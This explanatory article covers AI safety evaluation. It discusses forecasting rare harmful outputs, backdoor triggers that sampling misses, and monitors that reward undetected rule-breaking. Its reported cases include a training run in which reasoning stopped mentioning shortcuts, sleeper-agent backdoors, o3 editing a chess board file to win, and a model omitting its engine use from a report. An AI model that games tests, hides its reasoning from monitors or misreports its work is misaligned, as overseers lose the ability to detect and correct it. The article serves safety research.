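In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote questions designed to extract instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, made forecasts for much larger sets, and checked the forecasts against the full results. In a second test, they generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

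They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the factor by which the forecasts were wrong, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the worst question | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions that often produce a harmful answer | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 300 |
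| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but the errors were very uneven. For the worst question, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of the large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than 0.02. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten.

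A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The straight-line method underestimated the worst question's risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72% of the time.

Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It works because measuring a river does not make it flood less. Jones and colleagues also state their assumption that the test questions and the questions asked in deployment come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they warn that attackers may change their questions in response to the model.

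The method could fail even without a change of distribution. If a backdoor's exact trigger appears in one question in a million, a sample of 1,000 questions would include it about 0.1% of the time. In all other samples, the ten highest scores would come from ordinary failures, and the line through them would contain no information about the backdoor. Yet a million questions would include the trigger about 63% of the time. A less precise trigger, like that of the small Gemma model that responded to single tokens, might affect the forecast by raising the scores of some ordinary questions.

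A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test violates the assumption, because the developer would be measuring it only in conditions where the rare behavior is less likely. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to a model already in use, by tracking the highest probabilities as real questions arrive. That would avoid the mismatch, but only after release.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

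Whether training selects for behavior that escapes the tests depends partly on how developers use the test results. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes a model that is rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

Suppose, for example, that the model succeeds 40% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it, and that success earns 1 point. Breaking the rule then gains 0.5 points on average before any penalty. If the penalty is 2 points and the monitor catches violations with probability d, the average penalty is 2d points, so breaking the rule gives a higher average score whenever d is below 25%.

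Now suppose the model can break the rule in two ways, one that the monitor catches 90% of the time and one that it catches 5% of the time. The obvious violation earns an average of 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 points, obeying earns 0.4, and the hidden violation earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training will discourage the obvious violation and reinforce the hidden one, without anyone planning it. The developer may even have been trying to follow Pope's advice, but can withhold rewards only from the bad actions that the monitor detects.

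Baum adds that a model able to tell safety training from ordinary task training can learn to obey the rules only in safety training. The difference would then work as a trigger that no one chose. Baum's argument is about what training can favor and doesn't show how often this happens.

Google has published measurements of one such case. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, which is getting a high score through an unintended shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage.

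The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As it progressed, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

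An auditor who relied on the written reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and at most 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the hacking words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The model need not have wanted to hide anything to produce these results. Training penalized certain words, so they became rarer. For an auditor, the effect is the same as if an attacker had learned which words to avoid. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar pattern in 2025 from an earlier experiment, in which they deliberately penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped revealing its intention.

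Concealment of this kind can also accumulate over repeated attempts to fix a model. Suppose a developer retrains a model whenever a detector raises an alarm, and each round removes the bad behavior 70% of the time, leaves it visible 25% of the time and makes it undetectable 5% of the time. If the developer continues until the alarms stop, the behavior will remain, undetected, in 5 of every 75 cases, or about 7%. A detector that plays no part in training does not create this pressure toward concealment, which is one reason Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

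Other properties that help monitors may also be weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several have declined in the institute's tests of models before release. Google's results for its finished model were better than those for the small run. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

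### Do planted examples predict spontaneous ones?

Most detection rates for neural networks were measured on backdoors that researchers planted. Nobody planted the natural trojans, accidental triggers that the TrojAI teams kept finding, but ordinary training does not reward hiding them. It is still unclear whether results from planted backdoors also hold for misbehavior that arises on its own and that training may have made harder to detect.

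Evan Hubinger, who led the sleeper agents study at Anthropic, explains his team's approach in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He compares the team's language models to model organisms in biology, such as mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. He concedes that many results in mice do not carry over to people and that the same is true of his models, but he thinks researchers learn more from a concrete example than from speculation.

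The sleeper agents were meant to represent two dangers, deceptive alignment and an attacker who poisons a model's training. Hubinger compares the attacker case to the XZ backdoor. To imitate deceptive alignment, the team trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal afterward. The safety training had no access to this reasoning and used only prompts that set the year as 2023, when the models were supposed to behave well.

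One objection is that the models were just repeating the reasoning they had been taught. Hubinger thinks they were probably following an instruction, since they started out as models trained to do whatever they were asked. In his view, their reasoning still caused them to behave well in training and badly afterward, and the team wanted to study that causal link. Adding the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. This gives his view some support, because simple repetition would not obviously produce such a reversal, though the result does not rule repetition out.

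Hubinger says the study provides little evidence about how likely deceptive alignment is. It shows what could happen if a deceptively aligned model existed. Before the results, about half of the people he talked to expected safety training in the 2023 setting to have no effect on behavior in 2024, and the other half expected it to fix the problem. Both groups were wrong because the outcome varied with the model.

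If safety training fails to remove a planted backdoor, developers cannot assume that it removes every hidden behavior. Even if it succeeds, a spontaneous hidden behavior might still survive. Detection rates are the findings that carry over least well to spontaneous behaviors, because they depend on how the researchers planted the behavior. Microsoft's scanner found triggers that models had memorized from repetitive poisoned examples, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the clear traces they had detected.

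There is now also evidence of spontaneous misbehavior, although some of it concerns behavior that is not rare. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, and nobody had trained either model to cheat at chess.

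In November 2026, Hoang repeated a chess experiment with GPT-6 Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The instructions said that the test would measure the model's own ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the definition and did not use the engine in any of five attempts.

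Five attempts are too few to show that the definition always works, since a behavior that occurred 45% of the time would still be absent from five attempts about 5% of the time. But the contrast with 20 out of 20 is large, and it suggests that Astra had treated the engine as a permitted tool. If so, Astra left the engine out mainly because it didn't think it worth mentioning, not to conceal it. An auditor who counted the first 20 runs as deception would have mistaken the effect of ambiguous instructions for deception. Planted examples avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance what counts as bad behavior.

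In some experiments, the developers' training rewards one kind of misbehavior, and others that nobody planted develop with it. *The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes Anthropic research in which reward hacking led to sabotage and deceit. An auditor who searched only for the rewarded shortcut would miss the other two.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. Developers may have reduced the behavior, but Google's small run shows that cheating can also become less visible while it becomes more common. The easiest way to tell these explanations apart is to check what a model did. Hoang, for example, could see that the chess engine had run, regardless of what the model's report left out.
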